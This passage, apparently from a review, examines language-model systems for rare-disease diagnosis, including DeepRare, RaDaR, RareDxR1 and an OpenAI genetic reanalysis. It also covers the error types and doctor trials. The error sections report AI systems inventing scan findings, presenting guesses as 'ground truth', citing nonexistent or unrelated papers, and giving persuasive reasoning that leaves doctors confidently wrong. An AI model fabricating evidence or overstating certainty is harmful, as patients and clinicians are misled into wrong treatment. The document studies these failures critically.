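Agent systems also let the model decide what to look up. The most prominent is DeepRare, published in *Nature* in February 2026 (*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026)). A central language model plans the work, records what it has gathered and passes tasks to specialised agents. Together, these agents have more than 40 tools for extracting phenotypes, searching the literature and disease catalogues, finding similar patients and analysing genetic variants. The central model drafts a list of diseases, checks it against the evidence, and searches again if the evidence doesn't support the candidates. It then produces a ranked list with links to the evidence behind each step.

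DeepRare's developers tested it on nine datasets covering 2,919 diseases. Given a list of HPO terms, it ranked the right disease first in 57.18% of cases on average, 23.79 percentage points ahead of the next best method. For 168 patients who also had genetic data, it reached 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. This is a useful lead of about 22 patients, though the sample is fairly small.

The third often-quoted figure is 95.4%, the rate at which experts agreed with DeepRare's reasoning. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), ten rare-disease specialists scored the accuracy of the references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. The figure is therefore good evidence that a doctor can check DeepRare's sources. It does not mean that 95.4% of the diagnoses were right, because a system can cite accurate articles in support of the wrong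 disease.

DeepRare adds many things to a language model at once, so it is hard to tell from its total score which one the model lacked. However, the effect of its database of 67,795 solved cases was measured separately. On 370 published cases from the LIRICAL collection, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.5% of cases without the database and in 51.6% to 56.0% with it. This gain of 12 to 16 points is similar to Gemini Pro's in RareBench when its prompt included three similar patients. Solved cases show how a disease looks in real people, including the incomplete and unusual presentations that a catalogue entry omits. They can also give away the answer if the database contains a relative of the test patient or another report on the same person.

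DeepRare did much worse when a rival team tested it. In the RaDaR team's test on records from three Chinese hospitals, their own model included the right disease in its first five answers more often than DeepRare did, by 34.69 percentage points at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 35.43 at Xuanwu and 21.11 at Xijing.

The comparison was uneven because RaDaR read the full records while the team treated DeepRare as a phenotype-based system. The team warns against taking the result as evidence against phenotype-based methods, and its data support the warning. By subtraction, DeepRare found the right disease for about 98 of the 273 patients, and RaDaR found it for about 99 when limited to phenotypes. Nearly all of RaDaR's lead therefore came from reading the notes. DeepRare also accepts free text, so a fair comparison would give it the same records.

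### A written procedure

A test of whether limited clinical reasoning explains the difficulty should keep the model's knowledge fixed and change only how it works through a case. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*. Their system, liteOdyssey, combines an ordinary language model, lookup tools and a plain-English document describing how an expert diagnoses a rare disease.

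The procedure has eight phases. The model forms a first impression from the patient's most specific findings, looks up genes that could explain them, and drops genes whose link to a disease is poorly established. It then builds a case for and against each remaining disease. If its confidence is low or some findings remain unexplained, it searches for recently described diseases. Before answering, it compares its leading candidate with rarer diseases that fit the specific findings better. Mira's diagnosis would depend on the model starting from her extra finger instead of her obesity.

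The researchers revised GPT-5.4's written instructions without retraining the model. They based the first version on expert practice and had the model follow it on 50 published cases. For each failed diagnosis, a second model looked for the step that went wrong and proposed a change to the instructions. Clinicians decided which changes to accept.

On 1,243 published cases, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first 26.5% of the time alone and 59.3% of the time with liteOdyssey. The gain was just as large for diseases that were not among the 50 development cases (25.9% to 59.0%), so the procedure was not simply storing answers to those cases. Alone, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9% on the 873 cases from the Phenopacket Store, about the same as o1-preview's 23.6% on Reese and colleagues' larger set. This suggests that newer models had made little progress on coded findings by themselves, but the scoring differed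 and the newer sample deliberately included diseases that could not be matched to Orphanet.

Much of the improvement probably came from the lookup tools and not from better reasoning, because the model working alone had neither the tools nor the procedure. Two results point that way:

- For diseases with no match in Orphanet, which are often new or poorly catalogued, the score rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. A procedure can't supply the features of a disease that the model has never learned, but a database can.
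- Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, reached 57.2% on the Phenopacket Store cases with the same procedure and tools, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%. On the LIRICAL cases the gap remained wide, at 40.3% against 58.6%, and the small model sometimes went round in circles until it ran out of computing time.

The tools may also have made these tests too easy, because the public disease profiles they use may be based on the test patients' own case reports. Similar overlap inflated the scores of the matching program by Jiang, Fu and colleagues.

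The gains were much smaller on real patients. The researchers adapted the procedure using 50 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network and ran it with GPT-5.3 on all 515 in their sample. The share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first rose from 16.7% to 20.4%, or about 19 more patients. Among the 465 patients not used in the adaptation, it rose from 15.5% to 19.1%. Many of these patients had unusual forms of their disease, so a smaller gain was to be expected. Still, the gain fell from 33 points on the benchmark to about 4 on these patients, so the benchmark result is a poor guide to how much the procedure would help in a hospital.

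### Training on rare-disease cases

Fine-tuning puts the missing knowledge into the model's weights instead of its prompt. RareSeek-R1, RareDxR1 and RaDaR are all trained in roughly the same way. Each starts as a model that already writes out its reasoning, and is then trained on a large amount of rare-disease material and on worked examples of diagnosis.

RareSeek-R1 shows the stages most clearly. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang and colleagues started with a 70-billion-parameter model and first trained it on 149,341 texts: 48,852 hospital records with a confirmed diagnosis, 35,722 medical texts and guidelines, 30,101 case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. They then trained it on 17,477 chains of diagnostic reasoning that clinicians had validated. Finally, they connected it to a knowledge graph of genes, variants, phenotypes and diseases.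 They also put several other models through the first two stages and measured the average gain in accuracy.

| Test set | Gain from the knowledge stage | Further gain from the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| 4,306 records from the hospitals that supplied the training data | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| 283 records from other hospitals | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| RareBench, 1,197 phenotype lists | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Both training stages helped on every test set by similar amounts, which fits the view that models lack both knowledge and diagnostic skill. But the stages overlap, because a worked example about Bardet-Biedl syndrome also teaches facts about the syndrome, and tens of thousands of records that end in a diagnosis also give practice in diagnosing.

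RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first for 68.4% of patients at the hospitals that supplied its training data, compared with 48.7% for OpenAI's o1. It did equally well at other hospitals, scoring 71.9% to GPT-5's 57.8%, so it had not just learned those hospitals' way of writing notes. Its accuracy ranged from above 80% for rare cancers to 28.6% for rare immune diseases.

The training helped much less with coded findings. When Yang and colleagues replaced the full records from the training hospitals with automatically extracted phenotypes, RareSeek-R1's score fell from 68.4% to 19.2%. On RareBench, RareSeek-R1's first ten answers included the right disease for 57.7% of patients, compared with 57.5% for Exomiser. The knowledge graph helped most when a patient's record included a short list of suspicious genetic variants, presumably because variants narrow the part of the graph to search.

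In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models, with 14 billion parameters. They found that a model learns little from raw database entries, so they rewrote facts from the HPO, Orphanet, OMIM and PubMed as questions and answers. To create reasoning examples, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to diagnose patients from published case reports. When it failed, they showed it its failed reasoning, relevant facts and other models' opinions, and asked it to try again. They used the corrected attempts as training examples, whereas the usual method discards such cases. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct diagnoses, and they gave the model easy cases before hard ones.

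The researchers trained one of their models in several ways and tested each version on 1,025 case reports.

| Training | Correct disease in the first ten |
|---|---|
| None | 42.15% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.10% |
| Questions and reasoning examples, without corrected failures | 60.78% |
| The same, with corrected failures | 62.15% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in no special order | 65.56% |
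| The same, then reinforcement learning from easy to hard | 69.27% |

Reinforcement learning alone added ten points (second row). It rewards a model only for answers it can already produce at least some of the time, so it mostly strengthens existing connections. The gain therefore suggests that the untrained model had some knowledge it wasn't using, as Groza and colleagues' experiment with LIRICAL also indicated. The questions and worked examples supplied new facts and added more, about 20 points. The corrected failures, which the paper presents as a main innovation, added little more than one point.

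The gains were also smaller on unfamiliar data. The better of the two RareDxR1 models, which started from Qwen3, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 55.46% of the case reports, up from 32.68%. Those reports came from the same collection as its training cases. On 590 American hospital records, it improved from 40.34% to 48.98%.

RaDaR's training was similar, except that its 104,666 synthetic cases outnumbered the published ones by about two to one. The team then trained the model on about 14,000 pairs of its own answers to prefer the better one in each. RaDaR's advantage over general models was clearest on early case descriptions. Once the text contained the decisive test results, RaDaR performed about as well as gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1 across diseases of different prevalence. Specialist training therefore seems to help most with proposing a disease when there is still little evidence.

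### Diseases the training left out

All three models had been trained on many patients with the diseases in their tests, but there are too many rare diseases for any training set to cover. The most worrying result is MINT's. It ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training data, but in only 7.0% when it was not. GPT-4o, with no special training, does so in about 20% of published phenopackets. The comparison is rough because the patients differ, but MINT evidently learned particular diseases rather than a general method of diagnosis.

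*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on solved cases improved accuracy on familiar data but often reduced it on patients from other hospitals. The paper attributes this to models memorising pairs of symptoms and diseases. It instead rewards a model during training for looking up similar confirmed cases before it makes a diagnosis.

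The Qwen3 version of RareDxR1 did better with unfamiliar diseases than DeepSeek-R1, a general model almost 50 times as large. The study grouped its test patients by how many training cases had the same disease.

| Training cases with the same disease | Test patients | DeepSeek-R1, first answer | RareDxR1, first answer | DeepSeek-R1, first ten | RareDxR1, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 19.23% | 28.85% | 28.85% | 50.00% |
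| 1 to 18 | 544 | 40.99% | 43.38% | 56.62% | 67.46% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 51.28% | 69.23% | 65.73% | 88.34% |

RareDxR1 beat the larger model even on diseases for which it had seen no patients, and the team concludes that it learned to reason about diagnosis in general. The evidence for that is thin, because the first row rests on only 52 patients. RareDxR1 ranked the correct disease first for 15 of them and DeepSeek-R1 for 10. "Unseen" also means only that the model had no training patients with these diseases. Its training questions drew on Orphanet and OMIM, which probably describe most of them, and this may be why it did better than MINT on unseen diseases. The gap between 28.85% and 69.23% still shows how much a few dozen real cases help.

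RaDaR's developers used language models to write synthetic case descriptions based on the phenotypes of diseases with few published cases. This reportedly raised the share of ultra-rare diseases in the training data from 3.5% to 32.84% and improved accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy kept rising as they added more synthetic cases, with no plateau in the range they tested. This is good evidence of missing knowledge, since the cases supply little besides information about particular diseases.

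Synthetic cases, however, can't contain more than their authors know. If curators recorded eight features for a disease after reading about one patient, a thousand synthetic cases will all be variations on that patient. The approach should work best for diseases that have a decent catalogue entry but few published case reports. About two thirds of ultra-rare diseases would still be outside RaDaR's training. Retrieval also remains the easier way to add a newly described disease.

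### Genetic data and expert review

Most of these tests leave out the patient's genetic variants, although doctors often have to pick the one causing the disease from a long list. A study by Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, tested a language model on that task using the cases of 376 people that specialists had analysed without finding an answer.

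In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), researchers gave the model o3 Deep Research a file on each patient containing HPO terms, age, sex, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a filtered table of genetic variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, and quality in the data from the patient and usually both parents. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and set out the evidence. At least two members of the team reviewed each proposal under the rules that clinical laboratories use. The team counted a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it and the patient's doctors had told the family.

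The team first tested the method on patients with known diagnoses. The model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs in 48 of 51 cases with a variety of diseases, and the right diagnosis in both runs in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, that in one early case that seemed to be a miss, the model had flagged a second disease that the clinicians had overlooked.

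The unsolved cases gave these results:

| Group | Patients diagnosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

One of the 18 was a woman named Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. She needed a ventilator by 13 and was almost 28 when the team traced her illness to a variant in the gene HSPB8. In a patient with early psychosis, the model inferred that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the variant table did not list the deletion. It linked a run of poor-quality readings in that region to the patient's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

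Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team used. The other 11 diagnoses were new, representing 2.9% of the patients. In several cases, a public database already listed the patient's variant as harmful, but nobody had made the connection. The model did so by checking an old file against current knowledge, which doctors can also do but seldom have time to do for hundreds of old cases. The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026).

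The study is weaker as a test of what language models lack, because it did not compare the model with a version that had no access to the literature, or with experts or ordinary software reanalysing the same files. OpenAI notes that similar reanalysis studies of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains, so some of the 18 diagnoses might have come from any careful reanalysis.

The published accounts do not report how many of the model's explanations the experts rejected. If it proposed one explanation for every patient, 358 of the 376 did not lead to a diagnosis. Some of those may still prove correct, since a variant can fit a patient well but still lack the evidence a laboratory requires. The model gave each explanation a confidence score, which helped the reviewers decide where to look first. In the solved cases, the scores averaged 85.6 for consistently correct answers and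 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones.

OpenAI says that the researchers did not measure the workload from false leads, the time the experts spent, or whether the diagnoses changed anyone's care. Spichak reports that, as of August 2026, the Boston team still planned to measure them. The workload matters because the method is meant to save expert time. If reviewers needed ten minutes for each of the 358 failed proposals, they would have spent about 60 hours, which is not much for 18 diagnoses. If they needed a day for each, the total would be well over a year of one specialist's work.

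## Wrong, missed and overconfident diagnoses

Even the best of these systems gives many patients a wrong diagnosis. The harm depends on the kind of error and on what the doctor does next. If the right disease is third on the system's list, the patient may need only one extra test, but a confident wrong answer can lead the doctor to stop looking.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Documented example | Likely causes |
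|---|---|---|
| The wrong disease named | Tick-borne encephalitis diagnosed as an immune disease of the brain | Badly weighed evidence, missing knowledge |
| The right disease absent from the list | A very low enzyme level outweighed by a common antibody | Badly weighed evidence, missing knowledge, too few findings |
| The right family but the wrong member | CTCF-related disorder taken for Cornelia de Lange syndrome | Findings too general to separate the two |
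| A rare disease suggested for a common illness | Mostly known from error rates, not single cases | Too little weight on how common each disease is |
| Invented evidence | Parasite cysts "seen" on a brain scan that had none | Training that rewards plausible text |

The encephalitis case comes from *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), which tests models on images and text. The model correctly listed the fever, the abnormal scan, the raised cell count in the spinal fluid and the antibodies found there, but it diagnosed acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Doctors usually treat that disease with drugs that suppress the immune system, which are a poor choice during an infection.

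In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, three specialists reviewed 200 patients whose disease was not among DeepRare's first five answers. In 82 cases (41%), they judged that the system had reasoned in a logical order but given findings the wrong weight. For example, it sometimes gave too much weight to a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which many healthy people have, and too little to a very low level of alkaline phosphatase, the main laboratory sign of the inherited bone disease hypophosphatasia.

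In another 77 cases (38.5%), DeepRare named a disease that resembles the correct one. It often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, two genetic conditions that affect growth and development. The system had only HPO terms to work from, and the specialists thought these could not distinguish the two. A genetic test could, so such an answer may still lead the doctor to the right test. In 31 more cases, the system named a different disease with a related cause. Only 10 of the 200 misses came from false facts or misused sources. DeepRare looks up its facts, so a model without lookup would probably make more such errors.

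Confusing two diseases in the same family can still do harm. Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy both come from variants in the gene for dystrophin, a muscle protein, but Duchenne is much more severe. Mistaking Duchenne for Becker can delay the decision on steroids by years, a delay that *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* links to earlier loss of walking and worse heart disease.

To study why models miss some rare diseases, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested seven models on 158 unpublished admission records from a Chinese hospital, covering nine rare blood diseases. The best model, o1-preview, included the right disease in its first ten answers for 70.3% of patients. All seven did badly on the same four diseases, including Castleman disease and amyloidosis. These four had fewer publications than most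 of the others, and their records contained fewer words that pointed to the diagnosis. Acquired haemophilia also had few publications, but the models identified it easily. Nine diseases provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that models can identify a disease with few publications when the patient's record points clearly to it.

A model can also settle on an answer too early. In the test with images, a model kept favouring melanoma under a patient's nail even after a magnified view, a scan and a tissue sample all pointed to a benign tumour. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* compares 108 missed rare diseases with 108 missed common ones, and attributes 31 of the rare misses and 24 of the common ones to stopping too early. The paper concludes that rare diseases expose weak diagnostic strategy, but a difference of seven cases could easily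 be due to chance.

### Invented evidence

The invented cysts also come from the test with images. The patient had a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, which had bled. The model described cysts and the head of a tapeworm larva, and diagnosed neurocysticercosis, a parasitic infection. A doctor who read only the model's description would have found the diagnosis convincing, because the invented findings are typical of that infection.

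*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) traces a small model's invented claims to its training. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model the correct diagnoses for 18,388 patients and had it write out reasoning for each. The reasoning often included sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these examples and tested it on 2,000 other patients without giving it the diagnoses. Its output still presented a diagnosis as the "ground truth" in 678 cases, and the disease was wrong in 604 of them.

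When the small model invented a wrong "ground truth", its final diagnosis was correct in only 2.65% of cases, compared with 20.5% when it invented none. Removing the sentences from the training examples nearly eliminated this behavior, but overall accuracy rose only from 17.2% to 19.6%. Accuracy on the 604 patients for whom it had invented a wrong ground truth rose by about 8 points, so it would have misdiagnosed most of them anyway. The main harm was that it presented guesses as facts. RaDaR was also trained partly on reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the answer. However, RaDaR is about 20 times larger, and nobody appears to have checked it for this behavior.

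Invented support can also take the form of a citation. The team behind *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* tested five models on 36 scenarios about pairs of similar nerve and muscle diseases. Unless told to cite sources, none of the models it tested gave a relevant PubMed number. When told to cite one for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 numbers:

- 88 (15.3%) led to a relevant paper.
- 455 (78.9%) led to a real paper in an unrelated field.
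- 34 (5.9%) did not exist.

A real but irrelevant paper is the most misleading of these, because a doctor who looks up its number will find that it exists. A second language model, asked to check the citations, rated false ones as valid. The models had no search tool in this test, and the team was promoting its own system, which supplies verified citations. Search greatly reduces the problem, as DeepRare's 95.4% score for accurate references shows, but some of its bad references were made-up web addresses.

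### A hundred false alarms for one patient

Suppose that 10,000 people visit their doctors and one of them has a particular rare disease. A model catches 90% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 people who don't have the disease and at most one who does, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags would have the disease.

Detecting every patient would hardly change this, because there is only one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave ten false alarms, and about 1 in 12 flagged people would then have the disease. Another finding, such as Mira's extra finger, rules out nearly everyone flagged for common symptoms.

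The model's alarms would be right more often if it only had to say whether a patient has some rare disease. About 5% of people have one, or 500 of the 10,000. With the same error rates, the model would flag 450 of them and 95 others, so more than four in five alarms would be right. In practice that share would be lower, because many of the 500 already have a diagnosis and need no alarm.

Schumacher and colleagues point out that developers often leave common conditions out of rare-disease tools. Some older tools therefore can't avoid false alarms, because any diagnosis they give a patient with an ordinary illness will be wrong.

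In *RESCUE*, Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) searched for undiagnosed patients among 175,842 children's hospital records. Their language-model agents sorted the hospital's codes, trained an ordinary statistical model on them, and read the notes of the children that model ranked highest. At the strictest setting, a child also had to meet the criteria of ThinkRare, a set of rules from a Canadian children's hospital. This left 152 children, 31 of whom had already had some genetic testing.

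A genetic counsellor then reviewed 15 of the remaining children who had no record of later genetic tests, and judged that 12 should be offered sequencing. That is a good result, but perhaps only three to six of the 12 would get a diagnosis, because sequencing finds a cause in 25% to 50% of suspected cases. The system's strictness also made it miss children with rare diseases. Even at a slightly looser setting, it flagged only 3.5% of 2,049 children whom another registry listed as having one.

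Spichak reports that ThinkRare's flags have led to 21 diagnoses, with a "70% success rate". If that means 70% of the children tested, about nine other families went through testing without getting an answer.

For the patient, a false alarm means more appointments and weeks or months of worry. Genetic sequencing usually requires blood from the child and both parents, so following up 100 false alarms could take 300 samples. Sequencing can also find a variant that nobody knows how to interpret. Other tests are more invasive. A biopsy for suspected melanoma under a nail can permanently deform the nail, and young children often need a general anaesthetic for a brain scan. A simple first check, such as asking about a finger removed in infancy, can spare most people these tests.

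### RaDaR at each visit

The visit-by-visit study by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how a model might change the path to a diagnosis. RaDaR named the right disease before doctors suspected it for 61.06% of 113 patients and never named it for 13.27%. The patients had been ill for an average of 46 months before a doctor at either of the two hospitals suspected the right disease. About 40 of those months had passed before they arrived at the hospitals, and almost all the patients had seen doctors elsewhere.

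The team counted a doctor as suspecting the disease if the notes named it or the doctor ordered a test specific to it. On average, RaDaR was 1.62 visits ahead of the doctors. Its lead in time was 1.87 months (confidence interval 0.55 to 3.21).

A few patients account for much of the average gain. RaDaR was more than three months ahead for 13 patients and more than ten months ahead for five. For the patient with the fatty overgrowth, whose blood tests had found nothing, it was three visits ahead.

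To compare models, the researchers scored each patient as

score = 1 − V / (N + 1),

where N is the patient's number of visits and V is the visit at which the model first named the disease. For a patient with four visits, naming it at the first visit scores 0.8 and at the fourth 0.2. RaDaR averaged 0.47, gpt-oss 0.41 and DeepSeek-R1 0.37, so the general models were not far behind.

The study design favours RaDaR in several ways. The notes stopped at the visit when doctors suspected the disease, so RaDaR could only name it before them, at the same visit or not at all. It could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and an early correct diagnosis counted even if it was missing from the next list. The paper is inconsistent about whether the main results count all ten diseases or only the first five. Doctors may have suspected a disease before they wrote it down. However, the study began when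 patients reached a leading hospital, and Chen and colleagues argue that RaDaR could save more time if doctors used it earlier.

Before language models, other software could also identify some rare diseases early. Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019), in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis*, tested Ada DX, a program that calculates probabilities from a medical database. In 50 of 93 cases, its first five suggestions included the right disease before the clinical diagnosis. Doctors usually suspect a disease some time before they diagnose it, so this was an easier target than RaDaR's.

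### A randomised trial with doctors

The visit study did not test whether doctors would have used RaDaR's suggestions, so Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial in January 2026. They recruited 84 neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics doctors from 28 Chinese hospitals, and 76 finished. The doctors had a median of four years' experience. Each received five real cases from their own field, with the text cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test.

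The doctors first diagnosed the cases unaided, then tried again with help. The 40 who could use the internet but no language model improved from 11.50% to 28.00% accuracy. The 36 who could use both the internet and RaDaR improved from 13.33% to 49.44%. The difference in final accuracy was 21.44 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 11.20 to 31.68. Both groups spent a little under four minutes on each case.

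This is good evidence that RaDaR helps doctors name rare diseases in written cases. Its benefit is less clear in a clinic, where most patients have common illnesses and doctors can order tests. Reviewers did not know which group an answer came from, and they also gave credit for naming a closely related disease. The trial can't show whether RaDaR is better than an ordinary chatbot, because doctors in the comparison group could not use a language model.

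After each case, the doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When their answers were wrong, doctors using RaDaR gave a 4 or 5 in 65.9% of cases, compared with 27.1% for the others. The RaDaR group gave fewer wrong answers, so these percentages don't show how often each group was confidently wrong across all cases.

| Doctors' answers | Internet alone (200 cases) | Internet and RaDaR (180 cases) |
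|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 (28%) | 89 (49%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (20%) | 60 (33%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (53%) | 31 (17%) |

RaDaR moved many cases out of the bottom row, but some of them became confident errors. Doctors usually know when they have no idea what a patient has, but a suggestion from RaDaR with a page of sensible reasoning gives them a reason to feel sure. The reasoning reads much the same whether the disease is right or wrong. If a doctor was unsure about 100 cases and always accepted RaDaR's first suggestion, and half of those suggestions were right, the doctor would end up with 50 correct answers and 50 confident errors.

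Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured calibration error as the difference between a doctor's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A doctor with a confidence of 0.75 therefore has an error of 0.25 when right and 0.75 when wrong. The average error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it.

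Some of that gap comes from how calibration error is calculated. A doctor who is right half the time and always states the same confidence will score 0.5, whatever that confidence is. Doctors using RaDaR were right about half the time and scored 0.48, so their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other doctors were usually wrong, and anyone who is usually wrong can get a low score by always stating low confidence. At 28% accuracy, a constant confidence of 0.25 gives a score of 0.39. The counts of confident wrong answers are therefore better evidence of the problem than the calibration error, though the researchers describe this whole analysis as exploratory.

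### When the model is wrong

Yu and colleagues also tested how doctors respond to a model's errors. They had 28 doctors, from recent trainees to senior blood specialists, each diagnose five rare blood diseases. The doctors answered first from the record alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from o1, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The suggestions helped the trainees and the doctors from other specialties, who caught up with the specialists. The specialists did not improve significantly, and reading the reasoning did not significantly help any group.

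When o1's list did not contain the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. This is weaker evidence that the model misled them than Yu and colleagues suggest, because a list without the right disease can't be expected to help, and their main analysis combined unchanged answers with worse ones. The estimated odds ratio was 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800. The doctors rated the wrong lists as less useful, but only after the researchers had told them the diagnosis, so this doesn't show that they could spot the errors themselves.

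The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas told Spichak that people find it especially hard to learn from poor and uncertain evidence, such as that on rare diseases, so doctors may find AI errors harder to detect in these cases. In Viñas's research, doctors kept trusting an AI's judgement after new clinical information had shown it was wrong.

Yu and colleagues propose, among other remedies, withholding a model's answer when its confidence is low. This depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong. In the Boston reanalysis that led to 18 diagnoses, o3's confidence scores were much higher for its consistently correct answers. GPT-5.4 did less well in tests by Kesmen and colleagues. It declined to answer more often on the least common third of diseases and was still less accurate on the cases it did answer. Each third had 20 patients at most, so the pattern is uncertain.

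### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many patients and families consult chatbots. Yu and colleagues cite the widely reported case of a boy who saw 17 doctors over three years before his family, with the help of ChatGPT, found that he had a rare congenital disorder of the nervous system. They point out, however, that the family had clinical information that professionals had already recorded. They advise against self-diagnosis because untrained people often leave out findings and want a single answer, which can cause needless anxiety and mistrust of doctors if it is wrong.

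Mira's mother could easily run into this problem. She would probably type that her daughter is overweight and bumps into furniture at dusk, and might not think to mention a finger removed twelve years earlier. If the chatbot only listed rare diseases that fit the two symptoms, without asking about Mira's birth, nearly every family with the same question would get a false alarm, because most such children have common problems.

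Research on patients' use of chatbots is at an early stage. In *An Underexplored Frontier*, Zhan, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of language models that explain rare diseases to patients or communicate with them, and found 12 published up to March 2026. All 12 used ChatGPT, and most had it answer prepared questions. Eight measured accuracy, but few looked at real conversations or followed patients over time. Testing chatbots on prepared questions can't show whether a family delayed seeing a doctor, or asked for tests the child didn't need, because of what a chatbot told them. To measure such harm, researchers would have to follow families who use chatbots and compare their tests, delays and diagnoses with those of similar families who don't.

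### Choosing the first specialist

A model may also be useful before diagnosis, by helping to choose which specialist a patient sees first. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 629 patients with rare diseases. The models chose from 30 specialties, using only information available at a first visit. Two clinicians had decided which specialties were acceptable for each patient, often more than one. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, made an acceptable choice for only 71.4% of patients.

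Claude's score of 71.4% is only slightly better than the 68.7% that would come from always choosing the most widely accepted specialty in each of the five sets of patients. In the largest set, always answering "neurology" would score 69.7%.

The 78 patients from published case reports are a better test, since no specialty was acceptable for more than a third of them. The models were right for 59.8% of these patients on average, compared with 49.1% for three nurses and 45.7% for three computer science graduates with no medical training. The difference between the nurses and the graduates could be due to chance. The nurses had little experience of rare diseases, so they are a fair comparison for an ordinary reception desk but not for a specialist centre. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering did worse than the others, but only three of the 14 models worked this way.

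Getting a patient to an acceptable specialist sooner is a modest goal, but it could save them several appointments. Song and colleagues cite survey evidence that 22% of people with a rare disease saw at least eight health professionals before being diagnosed.

### Compared with ordinary care

Doctors working without a model also make these errors, except perhaps inventing scan findings. Nearly three quarters of the patients in the European survey had been misdiagnosed at least once. Specialists find these patients hard to diagnose too. In a comparison with DeepRare, five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, diagnosed 163 hospital patients from their coded findings. They could search the web but not use AI. Their first answer was right in 54.6% of cases, against 64.4% for DeepRare, and their first five answers included the right disease in 65.6%, against 78.5%.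 DeepRare's developers had removed 37 cases that doctors thought contained too little information, so both the doctors and DeepRare would probably do worse on unselected patients.

A fair assessment should therefore compare the model with ordinary care, which also makes errors, though with different consequences. Ordinary care typically fails by missing a disease, and the patient can lose years of treatment. A model that readily suggests rare diseases will miss fewer of them but will send more people without one for tests. If a doctor treats the model's short list as a set of possibilities and checks it with a few questions, this should take little time and could save years.

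Confident errors could cancel some of that benefit. In the RaDaR trial, the doctors with only the internet were wrong more often, but they usually knew they were unsure. An unsure doctor may refer the patient to someone else, while a doctor who is sure of the wrong disease may start treatment and stop looking. The trial ended when the doctors submitted their answers, so it didn't measure how often either happens. Chen and colleagues say that only long-term studies of real patients can show whether RaDaR changes their tests, referrals, treatment or health.
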